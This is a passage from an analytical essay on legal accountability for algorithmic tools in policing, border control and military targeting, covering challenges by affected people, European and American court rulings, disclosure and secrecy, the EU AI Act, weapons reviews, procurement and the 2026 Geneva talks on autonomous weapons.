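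This is a good answer to the worry about blame. The Israeli generals decided to raise the limit on civilian deaths, and on Wood's view that decision remained theirs however quickly a junior officer applied the limit. Wood's argument doesn't show that the limit was lawful, and it assumes that the people setting limits are acting in good faith and trying to comply with the law.

His argument works best when people can foresee what a limit will do. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for one hour has a fair idea of what it might hit, but may have no idea how many civilians a system will mark at an approved confidence threshold of 0.75, especially if conditions have changed since the tests. Nobody can set a fixed value for "excessive" in advance.

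A third reply is that people can inspect and test an encoded judgement in ways they can't with a private one. An auditor could run 10,000 old cases through HART, change only the postcodes, run them again and count how many ratings changed. A custody officer could not decide 10,000 cases twice, and would probably behave differently in a test. Software can also leave better records, such as the stored recommendations that let Hausman study the change to the RCA.

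Such tests can reveal a mistaken legal reading that no reviewer would notice by looking at one case at a time. However, auditors have to be allowed to run them, and scholars had to sue for the RCA's scoring rules. Auditors also need a legal view of what the results should be. A test may show that a postcode changes one rating in twenty, but a lawyer has to judge whether postcodes should affect ratings at all.

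Green's proposal would use this advantage. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Border agencies would object that publishing their criteria helps smugglers avoid them. That is a fair reason to show some details only to a court or an independent inspector, but a weaker reason to delay a bias audit until after the system is in use, as the Home Office did with Cerberus.

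## How an affected person can challenge the system's judgement

Reviewers work for the agency that runs the system, and auditors need the agency's permission or a court order to examine it. The person the system flags usually has neither, so their ability to challenge its judgement depends on what the law lets them find out and dispute.

### What a challenge needs

To challenge the system's judgement effectively, a person must know that software played a part in the decision, learn the reasons for its output, have standing (the right to bring a case) before someone with power to change the decision, and get a remedy while it can still help. A court can do little for someone who never finds out that the system was used, and even a good explanation is too late to prevent a deportation if it arrives a week afterwards.

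How much a person needs to learn depends on what they want to dispute. Suppose a border system gives a traveller an amber flag because she paid cash for an indirect flight. If she paid by card, she is disputing a fact, and only needs to see her record and have it corrected. If she did pay cash, but took the indirect flight because the direct one was full, she is disputing the output. She needs to know which facts counted against her, and the remedy is to withdraw the flag. She could also argue that paying cash for an indirect flight is never enough for reasonable suspicion. She would then be disputing the system's reading of the law, so she would need to see the rule itself, and winning would change how the system treats everyone.

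### Three people, four steps

| | Traveller coded amber | Person stopped after a face match | Family of someone killed in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing a system was used | Unlikely | Likely, if police use the cameras openly | Only through leaks or an official report |
| Learning its reasons | The officer doesn't know them either | Whose face it matched, but perhaps not how | Usually classified |
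| Standing | Possible, but she has little to base a claim on | Yes | Rare |
| Remedy in time | The flight has gone, and the next trip may raise the same flag | The stop is over, but a court can change the policy | At most, compensation or a change of practice |

The traveller has trouble even starting a challenge, because the authorities don't have to tell her about a border check and the Home Office can refuse a request for her data if answering would prejudice the prevention of crime. A regulator or judge might hear her complaint, but she couldn't say which indicator was wrong.

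Shaun Thompson, a community worker in London, got much further. In February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched his face to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. According to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the police accepted that both could bring a claim. But the claim concerned only a policy that the force adopted more than six months after the stop, and the court dismissed the claim in April 2026.

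The match was plainly wrong, so the argument was about the legal limits on the cameras. Thompson and Carlo said that the policy left officers too free to decide where to use them and whom to look for. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, explains how the force defines a crime hotspot, one of the places where it may use the cameras. The force divides London into hexagons, scores each on three years of crime data, and picks the top quarter in each command area, so about a quarter of an area qualifies however little crime it has. The judges found the policy clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, but a precise threshold will usually pass a test of clarity even if it is the wrong threshold. They did not decide whether the policy was proportionate, because the claimants hadn't raised the point.

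Thompson has said he intends to appeal. The force has begun a six-month trial of face matching on 100 officers' phones, according to Privacy International (2026). The April ruling relied partly on the policy's limits on where cameras may go, so it doesn't settle how freely an officer may use face matching on a phone.

The families of the children killed at Minab know more than most relatives, because people involved in the Pentagon's review talked to journalists about Maven. Other families may not know whom to sue. Ashley Deeks points out in the Miller Center's book extract *Losing public law values* that classification can hide whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a drone strike. The main statute that lets people claim damages for the US government's negligence excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In 2017, a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case about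 two men killed by a drone strike in Yemen, treating the decision to attack as a political question that judges could not review.

### When a score counts as the decision

Agencies often answer a complaint by saying that the software only produced a recommendation and a person made the decision. The EU's highest court (CJEU) rejected a commercial version of this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved.

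A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The article restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first interpretation of the article.

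The judges held that calculating the score was itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

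The border officer is in much the same position as the bank in SCHUFA, because Cerberus shows a result without the grounds for it. If officers acted on nearly every lead, the lead itself would count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. The Home Office could answer that a targeting team reviews each lead first. The strength of that answer depends on how often the team and the officers reject leads, and no published figure shows this.

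### The explanation owed

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an affected person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that she was creditworthy, so it did not explain the refusal.

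The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Checking whether the data is correct falls under a different right, the right of access, so a dispute about the facts is separate from a dispute about the output.

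This kind of explanation can also reveal how a system interprets the law. If ICE had to explain its detention scores to the woman in the earlier example, who crossed the border in 2005, it would have to tell her that without the 14 points for entering unlawfully, her flight score would have been −3 instead of 11. Her lawyer could then ask what a crossing so long ago has to do with whether she will attend a hearing next month. With a more complex model like HART, changing one fact at a time might reveal much less.

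The Austrian case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, also shows how slow the last step can be. In October 2019, a court ordered the firm to explain itself, and the order was final. The city authority responsible for enforcing it then decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had supplied nothing more. More than five years after the order, the European judges were still explaining what it required.

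### Police work and national security

Both rulings interpret the GDPR, which doesn't cover police work on crime. A separate 2016 EU directive covers that work and has a similar ban on decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention. SCHUFA's reasoning should therefore carry over fairly well. If a police force in the EU used a tool like HART, and only people with a moderate rating could enter a programme like Checkpoint, a court could treat the rating as the decision even though a custody officer signed the form.

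The ruling on explanations carries over less well to policing. It rests on a GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that does not appear in the police directive's right of access. The directive mentions an explanation only in its preamble, and it lets states restrict access to avoid obstructing an investigation. A person whose access is restricted can ask the data protection regulator to check the file, but may learn only that the regulator has done so.

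If officers really weigh the system's output against other evidence, the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The affected person may then lose the right to have its logic explained, even though they still need to know what the software contributed. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to explanation for some systems.

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so it is largely outside EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, and Thompson relied on it, but it sets no detailed rules for scores. British courts may consider the two EU rulings but don't have to follow them. The amber traveller would therefore do better to rely on the ban on solely automated decisions in the UK's treaty with the EU.

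### Inspecting a face match in New Jersey

American defendants often have a stronger way to get information, because prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help the defence. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, June 2026), a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court explained how this duty applies to face matching.

An informant told police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City that he or she recognised a man in video recorded nearby, and gave them the man's nickname and Instagram account. The informant had not seen the shooting. Officers ran the profile photograph through face-matching software. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten possible matches, while in another the top five matches were all pictures of him. Relatives and acquaintances later recognised him in footage from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

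Prosecutors argued that the software was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial, and that the informant's tip would have led to Miles anyway. The state's police chiefs said in a brief that it had played "only a minimal role" (NJSACOP, 2025). The court disagreed that the software was irrelevant and ordered the state to disclose which software it had used, including its version, error rates and database. The state also had to disclose how officers had used it, including the other matches and any edits to the photograph. Miles could use this information to question the witnesses and the investigation, or to point to another suspect.

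Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief, explained that police may set the threshold low so that the list of matches is always full. The list matters because such a search can return ten faces even if the man in the photograph isn't in the database.

The court did not give Miles the source code. Under its test, the state must first show good reason to keep the code confidential, and the defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it, for example through an expert. Miles's lawyer said he didn't know how helpful the code would be. Requiring these steps before releasing the code is sensible, provided the first disclosures are detailed enough to show whether the code matters.

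In 2023, an earlier New Jersey defendant, Francisco Arteaga, won the right to all thirteen items he had asked for, including source code. The New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reports that prosecutors then said they couldn't supply the details, largely because New York police had run the search and were beyond the court's reach. Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial on a robbery charge, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children.

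EDRM's *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose* reports that a Maryland appeals court reversed a man's conviction in August 2025 over the late disclosure of a face match, noting that police had no other way to identify him. Prosecutors had disclosed the match only days before his trial, according to the Public Justice Center, which supported his appeal. The trial judge offered to postpone, but that would have kept him in jail longer.

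These rulings protect people on trial. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, asks what they do for everyone else. If officers scan, question and release someone, that person has no prosecutor to demand documents from.

### Trade secrets, state secrets and the double black box

Companies claim trade secrecy to keep information from competitors, and a judge can usually address that concern by reading the material privately or letting only the other side's experts see it. The EU judges required the credit firm to give any disputed secrets to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests, and rejected an Austrian rule that generally put business secrets first. American judges also override such claims. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Provide ‘Just Walk Out’ Source Code in Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that one ordered Amazon to hand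 over part of the code for its checkout-free shops.

A government claims state secrecy to keep information from enemies, and judges are much less confident about second-guessing that claim. The effect of secrecy also depends on whether the case is criminal or civil. If American prosecutors refuse to disclose classified evidence that a defendant needs, the judge can dismiss the charges. In a civil case, the person suing has to prove the claim, and loses if the necessary evidence is a state secret. The traveller and the bereaved family would both be bringing civil cases.

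Deeks uses the term "double black box" for opaque AI inside a secret institution. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* explains that outsiders can't see what the agency does, while officials inside may not understand how the software reached its recommendation. So even a judge with full security clearance might see a model's output without learning why it marked a particular house. In the book extract, Deeks adds that agency lawyers may be unable to trace the data on which a contractor trained a model, and that the American freedom of information law does not apply to contractors. Power shifts to engineers, who build values into the software when they decide which outcomes to prioritise.

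Her account is about American national security, and it fits some of the cases better than others. A rule in Cerberus is secret but quite easy to understand, so a lawyer with security clearance could read and argue about it. A model like Lavender, as officers described it, would be harder to understand, but people still choose its training labels and threshold, and an investigator could examine those choices.

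### What disclosure would give away

Security agencies have a good reason for some of this secrecy. If the Home Office published its fifteen risk indicators, a smuggler could try to avoid them by booking a return ticket through a different agent and paying by card. Telling one courier about an amber flag could also warn the whole gang. EU law makes some allowance for this. A statute may restrict people's data rights to protect security, and need not give them a right to be told about the restriction if telling them would defeat its purpose.

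The argument for secrecy is strongest for indicators that are in current use and that suspects can easily change. It is weaker for a face-matching program's error rate, because knowing the rate doesn't help a wanted man change his face. It hardly applies to a legal definition, since telling the public that amber means "unusual" and not "suspected of a crime" wouldn't help a smuggler choose a route. Gangs also learn from experience, and one that loses four couriers on the same route will try another whatever the Home Office publishes. Agencies could often disclose a rule after they have stopped using it.

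### Substitutes for an individual challenge

British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who examine secret evidence on behalf of someone excluded from the hearing. They can test whether an indicator supports reasonable suspicion, but they generally can't discuss the secret material with the person, who may be the only one able to explain an odd journey. They would also need a technical expert. And they become involved only once there is a case, so they can't help a traveller who never learns that the system flagged her.

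Inspectors can review files without waiting for a complaint. They can pull 200 amber files, including those of people who suspect nothing, and check whether each contained grounds for suspicion. Deeks proposes an expert board with access to classified programs, perhaps modelled on the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, supports the idea but says the existing board would need a much wider mission and more resources. She also warns that the Trump administration was cutting oversight staff. Inspectors can often only recommend changes, and the affected person may get no remedy.

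An ombudsperson can look into one person's file without the cost of a lawsuit. But if the reply neither confirms nor denies that a flag existed, the person can't tell whether the ombudsperson understood the complaint.

Group litigation works well when the agency keeps records that can be counted. The New York detainees could show that releases had collapsed, which no single detainee could have shown from his own file. German campaigners challenged police data laws without having to prove that a search had harmed anyone. Courts can still exclude evidence about a system as a whole. In Thompson and Carlo's case, the judges refused expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover, because they considered the reports unnecessary for deciding whether the policy was lawful.

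Legislatures can demand secret information and change the law for everyone. Deeks wants Congress to pass a statute on high-risk national security AI that includes reporting duties, modelled on the rules for covert action. Patel doubts that the model fits. A covert operation is a single event that officials can report, whereas a targeting system may run all day and produce thousands of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which ones it wants to hear about, and its members may lack the expertise to judge what they are told. Patel also suggests publishing summaries of the lists of high-impact systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to keep. She points out that the government has already released parts of secret rulings by the surveillance court, including ones that interpret the law in new ways. Agencies could likewise release the legal interpretations in their software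 and keep the indicators secret.

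## Adopted and proposed rules, tested against the cases

A lawsuit or an inspection usually comes after officials have searched, detained or bombed someone. Governments and scholars have adopted or proposed rules that would apply earlier, when people write the law, buy the software, design it or decide whether to rely on it. Few of these rules are in force yet.

| Response | Status in December 2026 | Case it might have changed most |
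|---|---|---|
| Ban on some predictions of individual crime | EU law, in force | Chicago's list |
| Oversight and explanation duties for high-risk systems | EU law, postponed | HART |
| Public choice of the legal reading before coding | Partly required in Germany, mostly a proposal elsewhere | The RCA |
| Weapons reviews of decision-support systems | Treaty duty for weapons, unsettled for software that advises | Lavender |
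| Legal requirements in procurement | Proposed | Maven |
| Humanitarian law built into software | Research | Strike planning in Gaza |
| Contestability and visible doubt by design | Mostly research | Cerberus |
| Reasonable reliance | Proposed reading of existing law | The strike on Minab |
| Criminal liability of suppliers | Possible for individuals, largely untested | None clearly |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Talks until 2028 | None directly |

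### The EU's ban on some crime predictions

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the first bans took effect in February 2025. One prohibits software that predicts solely from profiling or a person's traits whether that person will commit a crime. The preamble lists nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car among its examples of such traits. Software may still support an officer's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

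Chicago's list is the closest match, because it scored people for future violence whether or not police suspected them of a particular offence. HART is harder to classify. Police had grounds to suspect the people it rated, since they had just arrested them, but HART predicted other, future offences. A force could also argue that the custody officer's own judgement meant the assessment did not rest "solely" on profiling. The Act separately lists some tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, so police may use them under certain conditions. A force in the EU could therefore probably have kept HART.

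Maps of likely crime locations, such as PredPol's, fall outside the ban because they don't predict what any individual will do. Under the preamble, customs officers may also predict where smugglers have hidden drugs, for example from known trafficking routes. If an EU country ran a program like Cerberus, much of its freight work would therefore be lawful.

### Duties that start in December 2027

Much of the police and border software that scores or identifies people will count as high-risk, so its developers will have to record what they assume their data measures. Under this rule, HART's designers would have had to record that they treated an arrest as an offence, and a regulator could then have asked them why.

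Developers must also build the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. A screen like the one in Cerberus, which omits the grounds for a lead, would have trouble meeting this duty. But the Act sets no minimum number of errors an overseer must catch, so an agency could formally comply without the evidence Green wants. Kaczmarczyk (2026), in *Iluzja kontroli*, asks whether a person's presence in the process amounts to genuine oversight under EU law or only an "illusion of control".

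The Act is more specific about software that identifies people at a distance, such as the system that wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers can drop this requirement for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, even if the decision wasn't "solely" automated. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A person whom HART had rated high risk could learn that the rating had ruled them out of Checkpoint. Other laws can restrict this right, and police will often have reasons to want such restrictions.

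None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers a German police platform built on Palantir's Gotham, but not NATO's version of Maven, which Palantir also makes. The Act would therefore have changed nothing in Gaza or Iran, and it doesn't bind British or American agencies at home.

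### Choosing the legal reading before writing the code

Germany's Constitutional Court has required legislatures to choose which data police may analyse and by what methods. In the United States, an agency could make similar choices through rulemaking, the public process that Citron accused programmers of bypassing.

Under this rule, ICE would have had to announce in 2017 that it planned to stop the RCA from recommending release. Lawyers could have pointed out that the statute still allowed release, and a court could have rejected the change if ICE had no good answer.

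American law doesn't clearly require any of this for software. Agencies can skip public comment for policy statements and internal procedures, and ICE would argue that the RCA only guides its officers. The law also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, an exemption that covers Maven and arguably the visa revocations. Rulemaking takes months, so it suits a detention tool that runs for years better than a detection threshold that engineers need to change within a week.

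A quicker option is to publish a record of each legal choice and its author. An entry for Cerberus might record that an amber flag justifies questions but not a search, which lawyer approved this reading, and when someone must reconsider it. The entry could leave out the indicators, so it would help smugglers very little. Requiring such entries would also force people to make a decision. Each of the West Point students would have had to record how to count offences, and someone with authority would have had to sign the entry.

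Existing registers give the public only partial information. British ministries must publish information about some of their algorithmic tools, with exemptions that include national security. The EU will register high-risk systems in a database, but entries on policing and border control will go in a non-public section.

### Reviewing decision-support software as a weapon

Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime. Buchan also examines whether the duty is part of customary law, which would bind states that have not ratified the Protocol, such as the United States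 and Israel. The United States does review its weapons under its own policy.

It is unclear whether software that only advises counts as a means or method of warfare. Binoculars and maps also help soldiers find targets and don't undergo legal review, but a program that picks out 37,000 people has much more influence on who dies.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria for deciding which systems need closer oversight. The system must depend on machine learning or similar methods that carry particular risks, such as misidentifying targets or getting worse after deployment. It must also contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person oversees it. A spreadsheet of targets fails the first criterion, and software that schedules truck repairs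 fails the second. Lavender and Project Maven are both on the paper's list of systems that meet the criteria.

The group calls all such systems "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", an unhelpful name for software whose users approve each strike. States that reject the name may also reject the oversight that comes with it, but a government could adopt the two criteria without using the name.

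Reviewers who examined Lavender's training data could have found that it labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. But reviewers who looked only at the software might still have approved it, because an army could lawfully use the ratings as one lead among several. The danger came from combining the ratings with a movable threshold and, by the officers' account, a 20-second check. A useful review would have to state the lowest permitted threshold and the minimum human check, and treat any departure from them as a new system.

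Updates create a harder problem. In an interview published by D-ITP (2026), Klonowska says that the law has no easy answers to constantly changing performance, because any legal assessment depends on the context. The statistics of testing show how demanding a full review would be. If a system's true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below e, testers need a run without errors long enough that

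(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n of roughly 3/e

Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A unit that operates in five kinds of terrain and wants the stricter standard in each would need about 15,000 tests for every new version. A computer can rerun stored images quickly, but people first have to collect and label images from the places where the army is fighting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others.

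A full legal review every week is therefore unrealistic. An army could run automated tests on every update and call in a lawyer only when someone changes a threshold, a training label, the kinds of target or the area of use. The engineer in the earlier example, who lowered a threshold overnight to catch camouflaged trucks, would then have needed approval.

### Legal requirements in the contract

A review comes late if a company has already built the product. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, examine this problem at the UK Ministry of Defence. Companies now start much military AI development themselves, and they have no legal duty to make their products comply with the law of armed conflict. The ministry could have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system that may break the law.

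The UK Ministry of Defence's own rulebook, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires its AI to comply with national and international law and with five ethical principles. Sari and Evans found almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the relevant section and three on law. The passages on assurance, which means checking that a system is fit for use, don't mention the law. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) records a similar gap. An MP asked how the ministry ensures that contractors comply with humanitarian law, and the minister's reply began with a contract clause on equality and discrimination.

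Sari and Evans want the ministry to separate legal questions from ethical ones, work out exactly what its obligations require, and give companies detailed expectations early. According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament, neither of Britain's two procurement routes guarantees that the AI it buys will comply. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends contracts that suit how AI works and a better market for independent assurance. These are all proposals, but the ministry has plenty of bargaining power. In 2025, it announced a partnership with Palantir that could involve up to £750 million of investment, and it is putting more than £1 billion into a network that links sensors and weapons.

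For a platform like Maven, the contract could require the supplier to show on screen when someone last verified each target, include "civilian" among the labels, and keep every version of the software. The verification date might have prompted someone to recheck the school in Minab. By contrast, the Pentagon's phrase "any lawful use" gives a supplier no guidance on what the law requires of the product.

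The hardest step is working out what the law requires. Sari and Evans give the example of the duty to give civilians effective warning before an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. The law doesn't define "effective". A ministry that specified "at least ten minutes" would be turning an open standard into a fixed rule, as a programmer might, but the ministry would at least have the authority to do so, and its lawyers could revise the figure.

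A ministry can also decide which questions to keep out of the software. Sari and Evans distinguish factual determinations, such as recognising a type of vehicle, from legal ones, such as deciding that the vehicle is a military objective. A contract could limit the software to factual determinations.

### Humanitarian law in separate modules

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that supporters of military AI argue it can improve compliance with humanitarian law. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) is one of the more detailed attempts to design a compliant system. It starts from NATO's targeting procedure, identifies the legal tests in it and gives each one its own module. A commander can delegate one test, such as minimising harm, and keep the rest, but remains legally responsible throughout.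 Machine learning might recognise objects, but explicit rules would handle the law so that an investigator could follow the reasoning.

The framework assigns numbers to military advantage and civilian harm. A commander first sets the minimum advantage that would achieve the goal. The proportionality module then rules out options in which the harm is too high for the advantage, using a cutoff ratio called p. The minimisation module chooses the feasible option with the most advantage per unit of harm. Here is an example with invented scores:

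| Option | Advantage | Civilian harm | Advantage per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Small bomb at night | 55 | 4 | about 14 |
| Cutting the phone line | 20 | 1 | 20 |

If the goal requires an advantage of at least 50, cutting the phone line is not enough. The system picks the small bomb at night whether p requires 5 or 10 units of advantage per unit of harm. If the army has no small bomb, it may drop the large one when p is 5 but not when p is 10.

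The two modules therefore differ in how much law they encode. Minimisation compares ways of reaching the same goal, and people often agree on the answer, since every commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten. Proportionality requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and no treaty sets the weights. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable commanders can disagree, for example about bombing a museum or a hotel where the enemy's leaders are meeting. They suggest that researchers could infer the weights from many past cases.

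Klonowska's objection applies fully here, because whoever selects the cases and scores the advantage takes over part of the commander's authority. If the cases came from the first weeks in Gaza, the system could learn that 20 civilian deaths are acceptable for one junior fighter. Letting the commander enter p would return some of that authority, but using the same p for every strike would repeat the problem with preset casualty limits. But in Asser Institute's *Klaudia Klonowska* (2025), she also says that legal scholars need to work with developers so that systems reflect legal principles.

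Minimisation is the safest part to build now, in a tool that displays the list of alternatives. Such a tool might have shown an Israeli officer that the army could attack a man on the road instead of at home with his family, if someone had collected information about where else he went. The framework is still a research model, and armies have no obligation to adopt it.

### Screens that leave room for disagreement

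Hildebrandt distinguishes between building a legal rule into technology so that people can't break it, and building in legal protection so that they can dispute how the technology treats them. The second is close to what designers call contestability by design.

A contestable Cerberus would attach a reference number and the dated version of the rule to every lead. An officer could then mark a lead as "not enough grounds", separately from "nothing found". If officers rejected leads from the same rule often enough, someone would have to review it. A traveller who later complained to a regulator could have the exact rule examined, even if she never saw it. The officers' answers would also make better training labels than the current box for marking a target "good".

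Interfaces could also show doubt better than a single confidence score does. In *Beyond Quantification*, Flynn (2026) interviews the law professor Sylvie Delacroix, who wants AI for professionals to let experts jointly express doubts that numbers can't capture. An analyst looking at a supposed barracks might wonder why there are small goalposts in the yard. The analyst could write that question, which a score of 0.93 can't convey, in a comment box, and the software could keep the target off the strike list until another analyst had answered it.

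ICE officers also need to see "release" as a possible recommendation on the screen, and military analysts need "civilian" as a possible label. These changes are easy to make, but officers may ignore the added options, as ICE's officers did with most recommendations to release people. A recorded doubt is more likely to help if someone has to respond to it before the action goes ahead.

### When is it reasonable to rely on the output?

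Klonowska's standard of reasonable reliance applies to the person using the system. Under this standard, a commander might reasonably use software to decide which of 500 buildings to examine first, but not to conclude that one of them is a barracks when a recent photograph shows children outside.

*Responsible reliance concerning development and use of AI in the military domain* (Boulanin and Lewis, 2023) used a similar term three years earlier. A related non-binding Political Declaration on military AI, endorsed by more than 30 states, calls on commanders to "exercise appropriate care". According to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, appropriate care means making conscious decisions that take account of what the system does, the user's training, the target, the surroundings and humanitarian law.

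A military lawyer or court could use reasonable reliance to interpret the existing duty to take feasible precautions, though it is not a separate legal rule. At Minab, they would ask whether staff could reasonably trust a label without knowing when it was last checked, given that they had satellite images and time to look before the war. For Lavender, they would ask whether a known error rate of about 10% called for more checking than listening for a man's voice. The same reasoning would help with Mobile Fortify when someone produces a US birth certificate.

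The standard doesn't need a number for "excessive" or "doubt", and it still applies when the software changes. Its weakness, as with tinkering, is that a practice can look reasonable just because everyone follows it. It would be better to compare what each unit did with what it could feasibly have done, using records of test results, available staff and ignored warnings. Even then, the officer at the screen may take the blame for a threshold that a general chose, so an investigator should also ask whether the general's reliance was reasonable.

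### Could suppliers be liable for war crimes?

The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) raises the question of whether companies that provide AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The court can try individuals but not companies, so the defendants would have to be executives or engineers.

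The statute covers someone who helps with a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. It also covers someone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime, knowing that the group intends to commit it. Selling an army a general-purpose database would not normally meet either test. An engineer who lowered a threshold after officers told him they meant to bomb rescue workers would be at much greater risk of criminal liability.

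Suppliers are moving closer to such decisions. In SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo explain that many AI products need the supplier to monitor and update them during use, and that armies without enough technical knowledge may depend on the supplier's advice. This involvement could also put suppliers at physical risk. Earlier in 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which raises the question of when a company that supports military AI becomes a lawful target.

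Criminal liability would probably have changed little in the main cases. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the court, and if the Minab strike was a mistake, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. The court does claim jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza, but a military team, rather than a supplier, reportedly trained Lavender. The threat of prosecution could also discourage cautious companies from asking how an army uses their products, because liability depends partly on what suppliers know. Contracts that require suppliers to report known faults would counter that incentive.

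### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that favoured a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

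The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a draft of the text from about 2 a.m. on the last day would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

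The final text, agreed on 21 November, gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. States will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was also positive but conceded that the outcome could look like a glass half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

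The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long argued for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, with limits on the rest. In August, its president and the UN secretary-general warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). After the conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

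Even the treaty that supporters wanted might not have covered Lavender or Maven. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, but people approved the strikes in Gaza and Iran. A treaty built on that definition could encourage armies to have a person spend a few seconds approving each strike so that the rules don't apply.

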